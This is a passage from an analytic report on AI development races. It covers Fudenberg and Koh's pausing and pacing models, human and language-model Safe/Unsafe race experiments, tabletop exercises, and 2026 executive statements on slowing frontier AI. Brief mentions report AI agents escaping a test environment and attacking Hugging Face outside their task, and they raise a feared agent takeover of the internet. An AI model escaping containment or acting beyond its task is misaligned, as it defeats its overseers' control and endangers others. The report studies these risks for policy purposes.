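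At these odds, joint stopping is no longer an equilibrium once ω reaches about 0.43. Racing is then the only equilibrium until ω reaches about 1.79, when news travels fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first. Even then, both firms may race forever, with a probability of up to 90% at ω = 2 and up to 30% with instant news, according to the formula in the previous table.

When a chief executive says that he would pause if everyone else did, it therefore matters whether he means that his company would stop at the same time as the others or only once it had seen them stop. If every company means the second, each waits for another to move. In the model, trust and information can substitute for each other only up to a point. Going first against a rival that is still racing is not worthwhile if ω is below 1/15, however much trust there is, or if the odds are below about 0.05, however fast news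 travels.

### Slowing down and starting again

Actual pauses are seldom permanent, and Fudenberg and Koh's second model lets each firm change its speed at any time, anywhere from zero (a pause) to one (full racing). A safety threshold, which represents how far safety research and institutions have come, advances at a fixed rate g that is slower than full speed.

Firms face no risk of disaster while the more capable of the two is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the risk rises or stays the same as that firm moves further beyond it. Unlike in the first model, pausing doesn't end the danger at once, because technology that is already too advanced remains dangerous until the threshold catches up. The alternative to racing is pacing, in which two equally capable firms advance at speed g and stay at the threshold. If one firm is ahead, it slows down or pauses while the other catches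 up.

To compare racing with pacing, Fudenberg and Koh reduce the changing risk of a race to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant disaster rate that would make a race starting from the threshold worth the same as it is under the real, changing rate. The other symbols have the same meanings as before, and there are three cases:

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
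| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | The faster growth of profits when both race outweighs the danger |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing | Each firm wants to do what the other does |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Racing isn't worthwhile even against a rival that races |

In one example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two boundaries, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. Two level firms on the threshold would each get 0.40 from pacing forever and 0.345 from racing.

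But suppose that one firm is slightly ahead. If it slows to the threshold's speed, its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would have gotten by racing from the start. If the rival slows down after catching up, the leader gets 0.370 by the same formulas. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is more than about a one in six chance that its rival will then slow down too.

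This required probability is low because the leader loses little by slowing down. It gives up its lead, but it is safe while it waits and can resume racing afterwards. It would lose more by giving up a longer lead. If the technology is already far above the threshold, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much and face too much danger while waiting for safety to catch up. Pacing is therefore easier to start early.

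Faster progress on safety also helps, because it leaves firms less to gain by moving ahead of it. Suppose the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant 0.3, with α and β as in the example. When g is 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. At 0.8, both racing and pacing are, and at 0.9, only pacing is. If the disaster rate instead grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can.

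Firms can also support pacing with a threat that if either one stops pacing, both will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the disaster rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat works if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. Above that level, a firm might not want to carry out the threat. The threat also leaves out the forgiveness that Askell and colleagues recommend, but this does no harm in the model because firms never misread each other's speed.

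### Capability that rivals cannot see

The results in the second model assume that each firm can always see its rival's capability. Real companies can see what their rivals have released, but usually not their internal capability. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag L between developing an AI model and deploying it. The AI model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

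Suppose both firms have agreed to pace and one secretly speeds up. Its rival doesn't notice for L units of time. By then, the cheat has gained a lead of (1 − g) × L, and more advanced models are already on their way to release. The rival can retaliate by racing, but it can't develop faster than the cheat, so it never closes the gap. A longer detection lag produces a larger lead and makes cheating more profitable.

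How much hidden development the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. The table uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5 again, but with a constant disaster rate above the threshold.

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

When the disaster rate is 0.6, the longest tolerable lag is about 5% of the average time before a racing firm would have a disaster. At a rate of 0.9, the lag can be about 55% of that time. At a rate of 1, racing isn't worthwhile even with a permanent lead, so secrecy no longer matters. Racing together is also an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but not certain.

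The paper suggests that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) work inside the company. For this to work as it does in the model, the evaluator would have to tell rivals about that progress, or at least warn them when the company had moved faster than agreed. A confidential report to the company's own board would not change L.

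In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disclosure could make a race between close rivals more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disclosure deters a firm from breaking away because its rival can see the move and respond. Whether disclosure helps two evenly matched companies therefore depends on whether they have a shared pace to maintain.

Assuming a fixed lag may be too optimistic if a pause lasts long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to restrain AI development while computing power keeps growing. This growth shortens the time a secret advance takes, so each country has less time to react even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. The countries therefore need more and more monitoring, and cooperation ends when monitoring costs one of them more than it gains from the agreement.

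The same thing could happen to companies that stop training but keep buying chips. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the maximum speed is always one. If it doubled during a pause and g were 0.5, a company that cheated could build three times the lead within a given lag, because its lead would grow at 2 − 0.5 instead of 1 − 0.5. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that cheaper monitoring, a faster response, and matching safety research written into the agreement each make cooperation last longer.

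The deployment lag also leaves out much of what makes internal models important. They can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped a test environment in July 2026. A company can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. If a hidden lead keeps growing this way, pacing is harder to sustain than the table suggests. The risk from internal models might make pacing easier to sustain, since a company that cheated would face the danger sooner.

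### How much depends on the assumptions

Both papers model two firms with the same opportunities, while the frontier has about five companies. The result for instant observation extends to any number of firms, but the calculations with slow news and limited trust cover only two. As a rough guide, suppose a company with four rivals needed the same 17% probability that all four would respond to its stop. If their decisions were independent, it would have to think each rival about 65% likely to respond. The actual requirement would probably be higher, since the risk would continue until the last rival had noticed. Two-firm models also can't show how the number of competitors affects speed and danger, which is the subject of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' one-shot model.

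Restraint may be easier when one firm is far ahead. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring confirms that a rival is a long way from being able to deploy artificial general intelligence, the leader can behave like a monopolist and put safety first. But today's leading companies are close together, so monitoring would confirm that the leader has reason to worry about its rivals.

The form of the risk matters at least as much. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger depends only on the leading firm and disappears when everyone stops. Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens if every active firm adds to the danger. The first firm to stop then makes the race safer for the others, which may encourage them to continue. In the earlier example, if one firm alone creates half as much risk as two, the latest possible stopping point moves from 3.5 to 5.2.

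If the danger remains after the firms stop, the results can change completely. A firm then compares the growth of its profit with the increase in risk from going further, because it faces the existing risk whether or not it stops. With a constant disaster rate, as in the worked example on slow news, going further adds no risk, so the firms would never stop, even with instant news and full trust. A higher level of lasting risk can also prolong the race, since firms that will probably lose everything have less reason to protect what they have. A leaked model that anyone can copy is closer to this case than to one where stopping removes the danger.

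Both papers also assume that firms know how large the risk is and agree about it, but real executives do neither. A firm that put the risk at half its rival's estimate would want to continue for longer, and each might mistake the other's honest estimate for bad faith. Trust would then depend partly on companies' beliefs about the technology, so evidence about the danger could affect trust as much as evidence about a rival's character.

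In these models, a disaster affects firms only by ending all future profit for both of them. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. But a company might survive an accident that hurt many other people, perhaps after paying damages or losing some customers. It would then have less to lose by racing than the firms in the models do, unless courts or regulators made its losses as large.

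The low levels of trust required in the worked example depend heavily on its numbers. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.3 with everything else unchanged, the minimum news rate triples to 1/5. At ω = 0.5, stopping together then requires a 19% probability that the rival is responsive, up from 9%, and stopping first requires 47%, up from 17%. A lower risk of disaster has a similar effect. With r at 0.1 and λ at 0.6, stopping first requires about a 38% probability that the rival is responsive.

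Fudenberg and Koh state that r should be greater than α − β in this setting, but their own example has r at 0.1 and α − β at 0.25. The values calculated above remain finite because the risk of disaster also reduces the weight of future profit. At r = 0.3, which meets the condition, the same three ranges of trust appear at higher levels. The order of the outcomes is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage. Neither paper estimates α, β or λ for actual AI companies.

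## Experiments and simulation exercises

The models so far assume that firms work out their best choice and act on it. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied how people actually behave in an online experiment, described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Pairs of paid volunteers played a game version of the SAFE/UNSAFE race, which Han and his co-authors had studied mathematically.

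### The rules of the race

Each participant runs a company and races one anonymous rival towards "technological supremacy". In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The payoffs in each round are the same as in the earlier race when exposure was impossible: each company gets 1 if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company gets 2.4 and the Safe one gets 0.6.

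The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The companies don't know which round will be the last, so they can't save an Unsafe move for it. The company with more steps at the end wins a prize of 100, and the two split the prize if they tie.

A company's risk of a setback is the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group. Only a company that wins or ties faces this risk, and a setback wipes out everything it earned in the race. A company that finishes behind keeps its round payments no matter how often it played Unsafe.

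Here is how the first three rounds might go for two companies, A and B:

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's earnings so far | B's earnings so far | A's steps | B's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | 5.4 | 3.6 | 4 | 3.5 |

A has been Unsafe in two rounds out of three. If the maximum risk is 60%, A's current risk is 40% and B's is 20%. If the race stopped here, A would have a 60% chance of getting 105.4 and a 40% chance of getting nothing, while B would keep 3.6. A can lower its risk by being Safe in the next round, but B would then draw level by being Unsafe. If both stay Safe, B can't catch up.

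### One stable outcome or two

Suppose first that each player picks one action and sticks to it for the whole race. The table gives a player's expected earnings over nine rounds.

| You, rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

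Write *m* for the maximum risk. Safe is the best reply to a Safe rival if 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − m), which is true when m is 51.5% or more. Unsafe is the best reply to an Unsafe rival if 68 × (1 − m) is at least 5.4, which is true up to 92.1%. That leaves three ranges:

- Below 51.5%, the only stable outcome is that both are Unsafe. From about 13% upwards this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would earn more if both were Safe. Below 13%, they really are better off both being Unsafe.
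- From 51.5% to 92.1%, there are two stable outcomes, both Safe and both Unsafe, so this is an assurance game.
- Above 92.1%, the only stable outcome is that both are Safe.

The 10% group therefore played a game with one stable outcome, while the 60% and 90% groups each played a game with two. The game at 60% requires much more trust in the rival than the game at 90%. By the formula for the assurance game, a player at 60% should be Safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to be Safe, while at 90% a likelihood of 3% is enough.

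Real participants could change their minds every round, which undermines unconditional restraint. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a player can play Unsafe once, then Safe for the rest of the race, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, playing Unsafe once carries a 10% chance of a setback but earns 99.4 on average, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

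Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting Safe and the other starting Unsafe. With these added, both players are Unsafe almost throughout in every equilibrium at 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy, which keeps both Safe for the whole race. Always being Safe, regardless of the rival's moves, is never an equilibrium.

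The result at 90% depends on an odd feature of the rules. A player who starts Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the rest of the game, so it loses the prize but never risks a setback. Over nine rounds, this strategy scores 16.6, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival from the start, so a player does better by losing on purpose. Coming second would not protect a real company from a disaster caused by a competitor.

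### What participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 finished. Participants had to pass a comprehension test first. The main statistical analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on.

Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered their predictions that participants would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that participants' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction was correct. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. Their attitude to risk, measured by a separate task in which each picked one of six gambles, hardly predicted their conduct in the race.

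The first of these null results is surprising because the required trust falls so far between 60% and 90%. If the firms in the researchers' model strongly favoured copying successful strategies and made few mistakes, they would play Unsafe 98% of the time at 60% and 2% at 90%. The researchers could match the observed pattern only by assuming much weaker imitation and more random behaviour. People facing a complicated penalty at the end of a race evidently respond to it less precisely than the firms in the models do.

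After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10% group, where 64% of choices were Unsafe, significantly more than in the other two groups in a simple comparison. But they ran this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other factors. Self-interest also doesn't fully explain the 10% group's choices. More than a third were Safe, although two players who were always Unsafe would have earned slightly more than two who were always Safe. The label "SAFE" may have suggested a norm, or some people may have been confused.

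The findings in the paper's title and abstract come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the preregistered ones had failed. The clearest finding is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient is 0.607 (an odds ratio of about 1.83) for a player whose own last move was Safe and whose lead or deficit was average. If such a player would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, a rival's Unsafe move is associated with a chance of about 65%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 73%.

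The other coefficients in the same regression show how this combines with a player's own last move and position in the race:

| Own last move | Rival's last move | Odds of Unsafe, relative to the first row | Change in those odds for each step further behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | × 1.34 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.83 | × 1.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.82 | × 0.84 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.26 | × 0.81 |

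Falling behind is associated with more Unsafe play mainly when both companies have just been Safe. Players who have just been Unsafe are somewhat more likely to be Unsafe again when they are further ahead. Even the effect in the first row only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. I would put much less weight on falling behind than the title suggests.

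People who chose Unsafe in round one had about 24% higher odds of choosing it again in later rounds, controlling for the other variables in the regression, though this estimate falls just short of statistical significance.

The evidence that players respond to their rivals is stronger, but the size of the response is also uncertain. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, the coefficient on the rival's last move drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057), an odds ratio of about 1.33. A website matched the partners without regard to their habits, so if both members of a pair drift towards Unsafe play, they have probably influenced each other. It is less clear whether they were reacting to the last move or to the race as a whole. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the coefficients describe associations, not causes, since each move depends on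 everything that came before it.

Together, these factors explain little of what any one person did, but the pattern resembles conditional restraint. Because the regression controls for the gap between the companies, a rival's Unsafe move seems to matter beyond the half step it gains. A participant might have been retaliating, or might have concluded that the rival would be Unsafe again. Separating these explanations would require a measure of what participants expected. The researchers asked only after the race, in an open question, whether people had expected their competitor to be Safe or Unsafe more often, and the analysis uses only the choices.

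### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with AI language models instead of people. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the two-player version, and two small OpenAI models also played in groups of three, four and five.

A model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so the researchers first tested comprehension. They thoroughly tested only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly and made no mistakes when looking up the payments for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of a race from its history only 37% of the time, updated that state after a move 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17% of the time.

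Its moves also depended on irrelevant details. The researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and told different stories around the same rules. The rate of Unsafe play shifted by up to 34 percentage points when P stood for Safe, but did not change when Q did. The larger models may well follow the game better, but without the same audit nobody can tell whether their moves reflect strategy.

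Average rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% to 83%, with people in between. The next table shows these averages and the information that best predicted each player's next move. To identify that information, Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model for each kind of player to predict Unsafe choices and measured how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions.

| Player | Unsafe, rounds 1–5 | Weight of rival's last move | Weight of gap in the race | Weight of maximum risk |
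|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% | 22% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% | 35% |

People and GPT-5.4-nano play Unsafe at almost the same average rate, but the rival's last move is the best predictor of people's choices and barely helps predict GPT-5.4-nano's. Someone who saw only the averages might expect both to respond alike if a rival switched to Safe. Claude Sonnet 5's choices have predictors similar to those for people, but it plays Unsafe less than half as often as people do.

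The weights may also overstate how strongly Claude Opus 5 responds to its rival. The model chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at 10% maximum risk and in almost none at 90%. Its opponent, another copy of the same model, did the same, so the opponent's last move mostly indicated the risk level. The prediction for people is only slightly better than chance, which fits the low explanatory power of the original regressions.

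The title refers to the variety of human play. When the researchers grouped similar races without defining the groups beforehand, they found eleven patterns. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. This variety matters because the frontier has about five companies, and an average over hundreds of people does little to predict how any one company would react.

GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time in groups of three, 27% in groups of four and 22% in groups of five. GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87%. These figures don't isolate the effect of an extra competitor on restraint, because the payments also change with group size. Two Safe players each earn 1 per round, but five Safe players share the same market and each lose 0.2 per round.

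Across the language models tested, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference. A simulated company run by a language model may therefore behave mostly as its designer described it, which makes such simulations weak evidence about real companies.

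### Tabletop exercises

Simulation exercises are less controlled than experiments but present a richer situation. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game that a group of academics has developed since 2019, players use cards and dice to act out a contest to build AI that would transform society. Some play the United States or China, and others play developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that six years of these games support the common worry that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

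Unlike participants in the laboratory race, players in the simulation game can bargain, make promises and break them. Their recurring slide into recklessness is therefore worth taking seriously as a warning about how trust can fail. But the game's premise is that everyone is trying to build transformative AI, and its rules determine how much a careful player loses. No comparison group plays under different rules, so players may race because of competition in general or because this game is designed as a race. The facilitators who run the games also draw the lessons from them.

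Two games run by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, show how much the starting assumptions matter. In one, the scenario made the American government unusually worried and competent. It led an international agreement to pause, and humanity kept control. In the other, the scenario gave those qualities to China instead, but China had too little leverage to get a pause, and the AI systems won. The people playing AI companies acted as they expected real companies to act, so the games reflect what informed observers believe about the companies but can't confirm those beliefs.

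The second game suggests a hypothesis that might apply to companies. A cautious developer that is behind may have nothing to offer a leader that doubts the danger, because the leader already expects to win. The models in which news travels slowly and trust is limited can't represent this because they treat both firms as equals. The same game included a power struggle inside one American AI company, in which physical control of the computers became important. A rival that had based its expectations on the chief executive's known views could have been badly wrong about what that company would do next.

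To test such ideas, organisers would have to run one scenario many times with different players and vary a single feature at random. For example, they could let only half the teams see their rivals' training runs. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as restraint.

### From the laboratory to companies

The tendency to answer an Unsafe move with another is the finding most likely to carry over outside the laboratory, since it doesn't depend on an unusual liking for risk. It also fits the wider literature. Fernández Domingos and Han note that copying the other player's last move is among the strategies researchers most often infer from repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. The size of the effect, however, is specific to the game's very particular conditions.

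After each round, the screen showed participants their rival's move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the detection lag was one round and the news was always accurate. Companies seldom see a rival's training or testing, so they would have to react to a guess. A company might then fail to reciprocate a rival's restraint because it didn't notice it, or retaliate for a rumoured breach that never happened.

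The prize of 100 units was worth only £2, and an Unsafe choice against a Safe rival paid about 5 pence. Such small sums may make people careless about the setback, which for a company could mean ruin. Nine rounds of mutual Safe play paid 9 units in total, less than a tenth of the prize, so participants' earnings depended almost entirely on finishing first, unlike those of a company with large current revenue.

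Each participant also ran only one race, against a stranger, with two minutes for each decision. Executives know their main rivals and have watched them through many releases, which should give them better grounds for trust or distrust than any participant had. They also have a reputation with those rivals to protect, which an anonymous player lacks.

The players couldn't talk to each other, whereas executives give interviews and publish commitments. When there are two stable outcomes, talking might help both sides settle on the safer one. But even in this game, a promise alone would be weak evidence of what a player intends. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player who plans to be Unsafe throughout expects a payoff of 48.6 against a Safe rival and 27.2 against an Unsafe one. That player therefore has as much reason to promise restraint as a player who means it.

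A company's decision usually involves several people, including executives, safety staff, lawyers and board members. They may correct one another's impulses, making the company slower to retaliate than an individual, or they may reinforce a shared fear of losing. The experiment can't show which is more common, because every player decided alone.

Finally, a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in most of the models above the disaster is shared. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people would hold back to avoid a shared disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that future experiments add monitoring, commitments, liability and coordinated slowdowns. A simple first step would be to show each player the rival's moves two or three rounds late, with the payments unchanged, and measure how quickly reciprocity weakens as the detection lag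 grows.

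## What executives and employees say they expect of rivals

In 2026, several chief executives of AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. Their statements are evidence about what they expect of rivals. Chief executives know their own companies' plans better than any outsider does, but they also gain if competitors, investors or legislators believe them.

### Anthropic on pausing alone

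Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic in June 2026. It is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Near the end, they say they think the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expect that Anthropic would slow or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

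Their terms would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. The companies would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead.

Favaro and Clark concede that any one company could pause immediately, but they think this would accomplish much less. It would change which company leads without starting the wider deliberation they consider missing. If a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone might be less safe.

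This argument assumes that everyone else carries on as before. Critics can reply that a pause by a leading company would change what governments, staff and rivals do.

Governments may discount warnings from a company that goes on selling the product it warns about. A company that gave up months of revenue would be harder to dismiss. Later events support the first claim. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in September. So words alone had very little effect on legislators. Nobody knows whether a pause would have had more, and Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had refused to slow down.

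The best evidence about staff comes from Amodei himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, one company's restraint influences its rivals through the labour market. But he adds that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and a company that pauses may stop leading. He also doesn't name the practices, and a rival's adoption of one it could copy in a week would be weak evidence about whether it would stop training.

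Within hours of Anthropic promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made the same promise. This required only a modest sacrifice, but a pause would require a larger one. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader could well lose its place by pausing for three months, as Favaro and Clark expect.

They are probably right about the ranking, but they leave out the chance that a rival would slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a firm with a narrow lead, a chance of about one in six that the rival would respond was enough to make slowing down worthwhile. No one has measured that chance for these companies. One company could test it with a short pause and a published end date, though it would risk its lead. An open-ended pause would risk much more while the chance of a response is still unknown.

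### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and a later copy has 1,386 signatories. The signatories warn that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They write that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to back international work on technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research. They neither ask any company to slow down now nor promise that their own employers will.

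Of the first 20 people on the July list, eight are at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, and three at Meta. The other is the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller company. These 20 aren't representative of the whole list, because it opens with prominent people. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but no one who works for Musk.

John Schulman, the Thinking Machines scientist, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

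A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is hard to achieve through private assurances. Suppose firms A and B are in the assurance game in which each holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to hold back. Both want mutual restraint, and each has privately written to the other to say so. A has read B's letter but thinks there is only a 60% chance that B has read and believed A's. If B hasn't, B will expect A to race and will race too. A therefore thinks B is at most 60% likely to hold back, so A races, even if B did read and believe the letter.

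A public list removes that doubt, because A knows that B can see it too. Employees also learn from it how many colleagues share their worry, which makes it safer to speak up, and executives learn which senior people might object if the company refused to take part in a slowdown. A private agreement could be more exact about dates, limits and penalties, but employees and the public couldn't tell who had broken it.

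The July statement made it common knowledge only that senior people at competing companies want tools for pacing, though. Their signatures don't show what they would do with the tools, or whether they could persuade their employers. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of trust, two firms stop together only if they share an expectation about when to stop, and the statement doesn't specify a date or a trigger.

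Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, wrote that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei's position hardened over the summer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he asked for mandatory testing of powerful models, patterned on aviation safety, and for a government power to block their release. He thought stronger measures might become necessary but that it was too early to propose them. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly.

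Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

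He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little in the extra months from the weak models of that time. Current models show in detail how AI goes wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the danger. Under pacing, companies would continue training but take the time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

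The plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators get ongoing, employee-like access to each company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects legal obstacles and wants government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses the most feasible and a full pause the hardest, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

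Only the first step was unilateral, and it concerns checking, not speed. Any limit on Anthropic's pace was still conditional on others.

Three rivals replied the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes the four biggest labs as all endorsing slower development within nine hours, but the three rivals committed to much less in their replies than that description suggests.

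| Speaker | What he endorsed | What he promised | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | The essay, in three words: "Dario is right" | Nothing | Every specific measure |
| Altman, OpenAI | The need to pace, and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators at OpenAI | How much OpenAI would slow, and whether it would slow alone |
| Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay | Nothing specific | The details, which he said needed working through |

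Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reported that Hassabis also linked the essay to his company's recent call for an industry standards body. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Musk, who supported slowing down, had already signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development.

In the following days, Altman said he saw no need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before starting on safety, The Indian Express reported. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That comes close to a promise of unilateral restraint, but he didn't define recklessness, so a rival couldn't use it to predict when OpenAI would stop.

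Other executives had reservations. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent auditors and wanted mechanisms to put the proposals into practice, but insisted that a handful of entities must not control AI. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement, but Meta was not among Berkowitz's four labs, so a senior researcher's signature is a weak guide to what the company will do.

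### The developers who might not slow down

Amodei warned that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

The evidence that Chinese developers would carry on is mostly indirect. Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind in China. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The newspaper's hostility suggests that the Chinese government distrusts the proposal, but it is weak evidence of what Moonshot AI would do if its American competitors verifiably slowed down.

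The evidence on what American companies would lose is better. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the benefits of following closely. Followers can train on the outputs of American models, copy proven ways to save computing power, and read about techniques that others have discovered. If these benefits are worth about six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, followers lose about six months of fresh material and the gap might hardly change. If American companies limited computing power or automated research instead, the gap would shrink, but it probably wouldn't disappear.

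Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* by comparing computing power. The United States has about nine times as much as China, and as AI takes over more of the research, adding computing power becomes more like adding researchers. Parrack also considers how the United States could lose this advantage, for instance if export controls broke down or if China pooled its computing power and the Americans couldn't.

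Both arguments imply that an American company would lose less by holding back if China didn't slow down, so it would need less trust to do so, though neither makes a Chinese slowdown more likely. But holding back releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, as ChinaTalk points out, so the option that best protects the lead also does the least to reduce the danger from internal models.

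The length of the slowdown matters too, because a lead of months allows a slowdown of months, not years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

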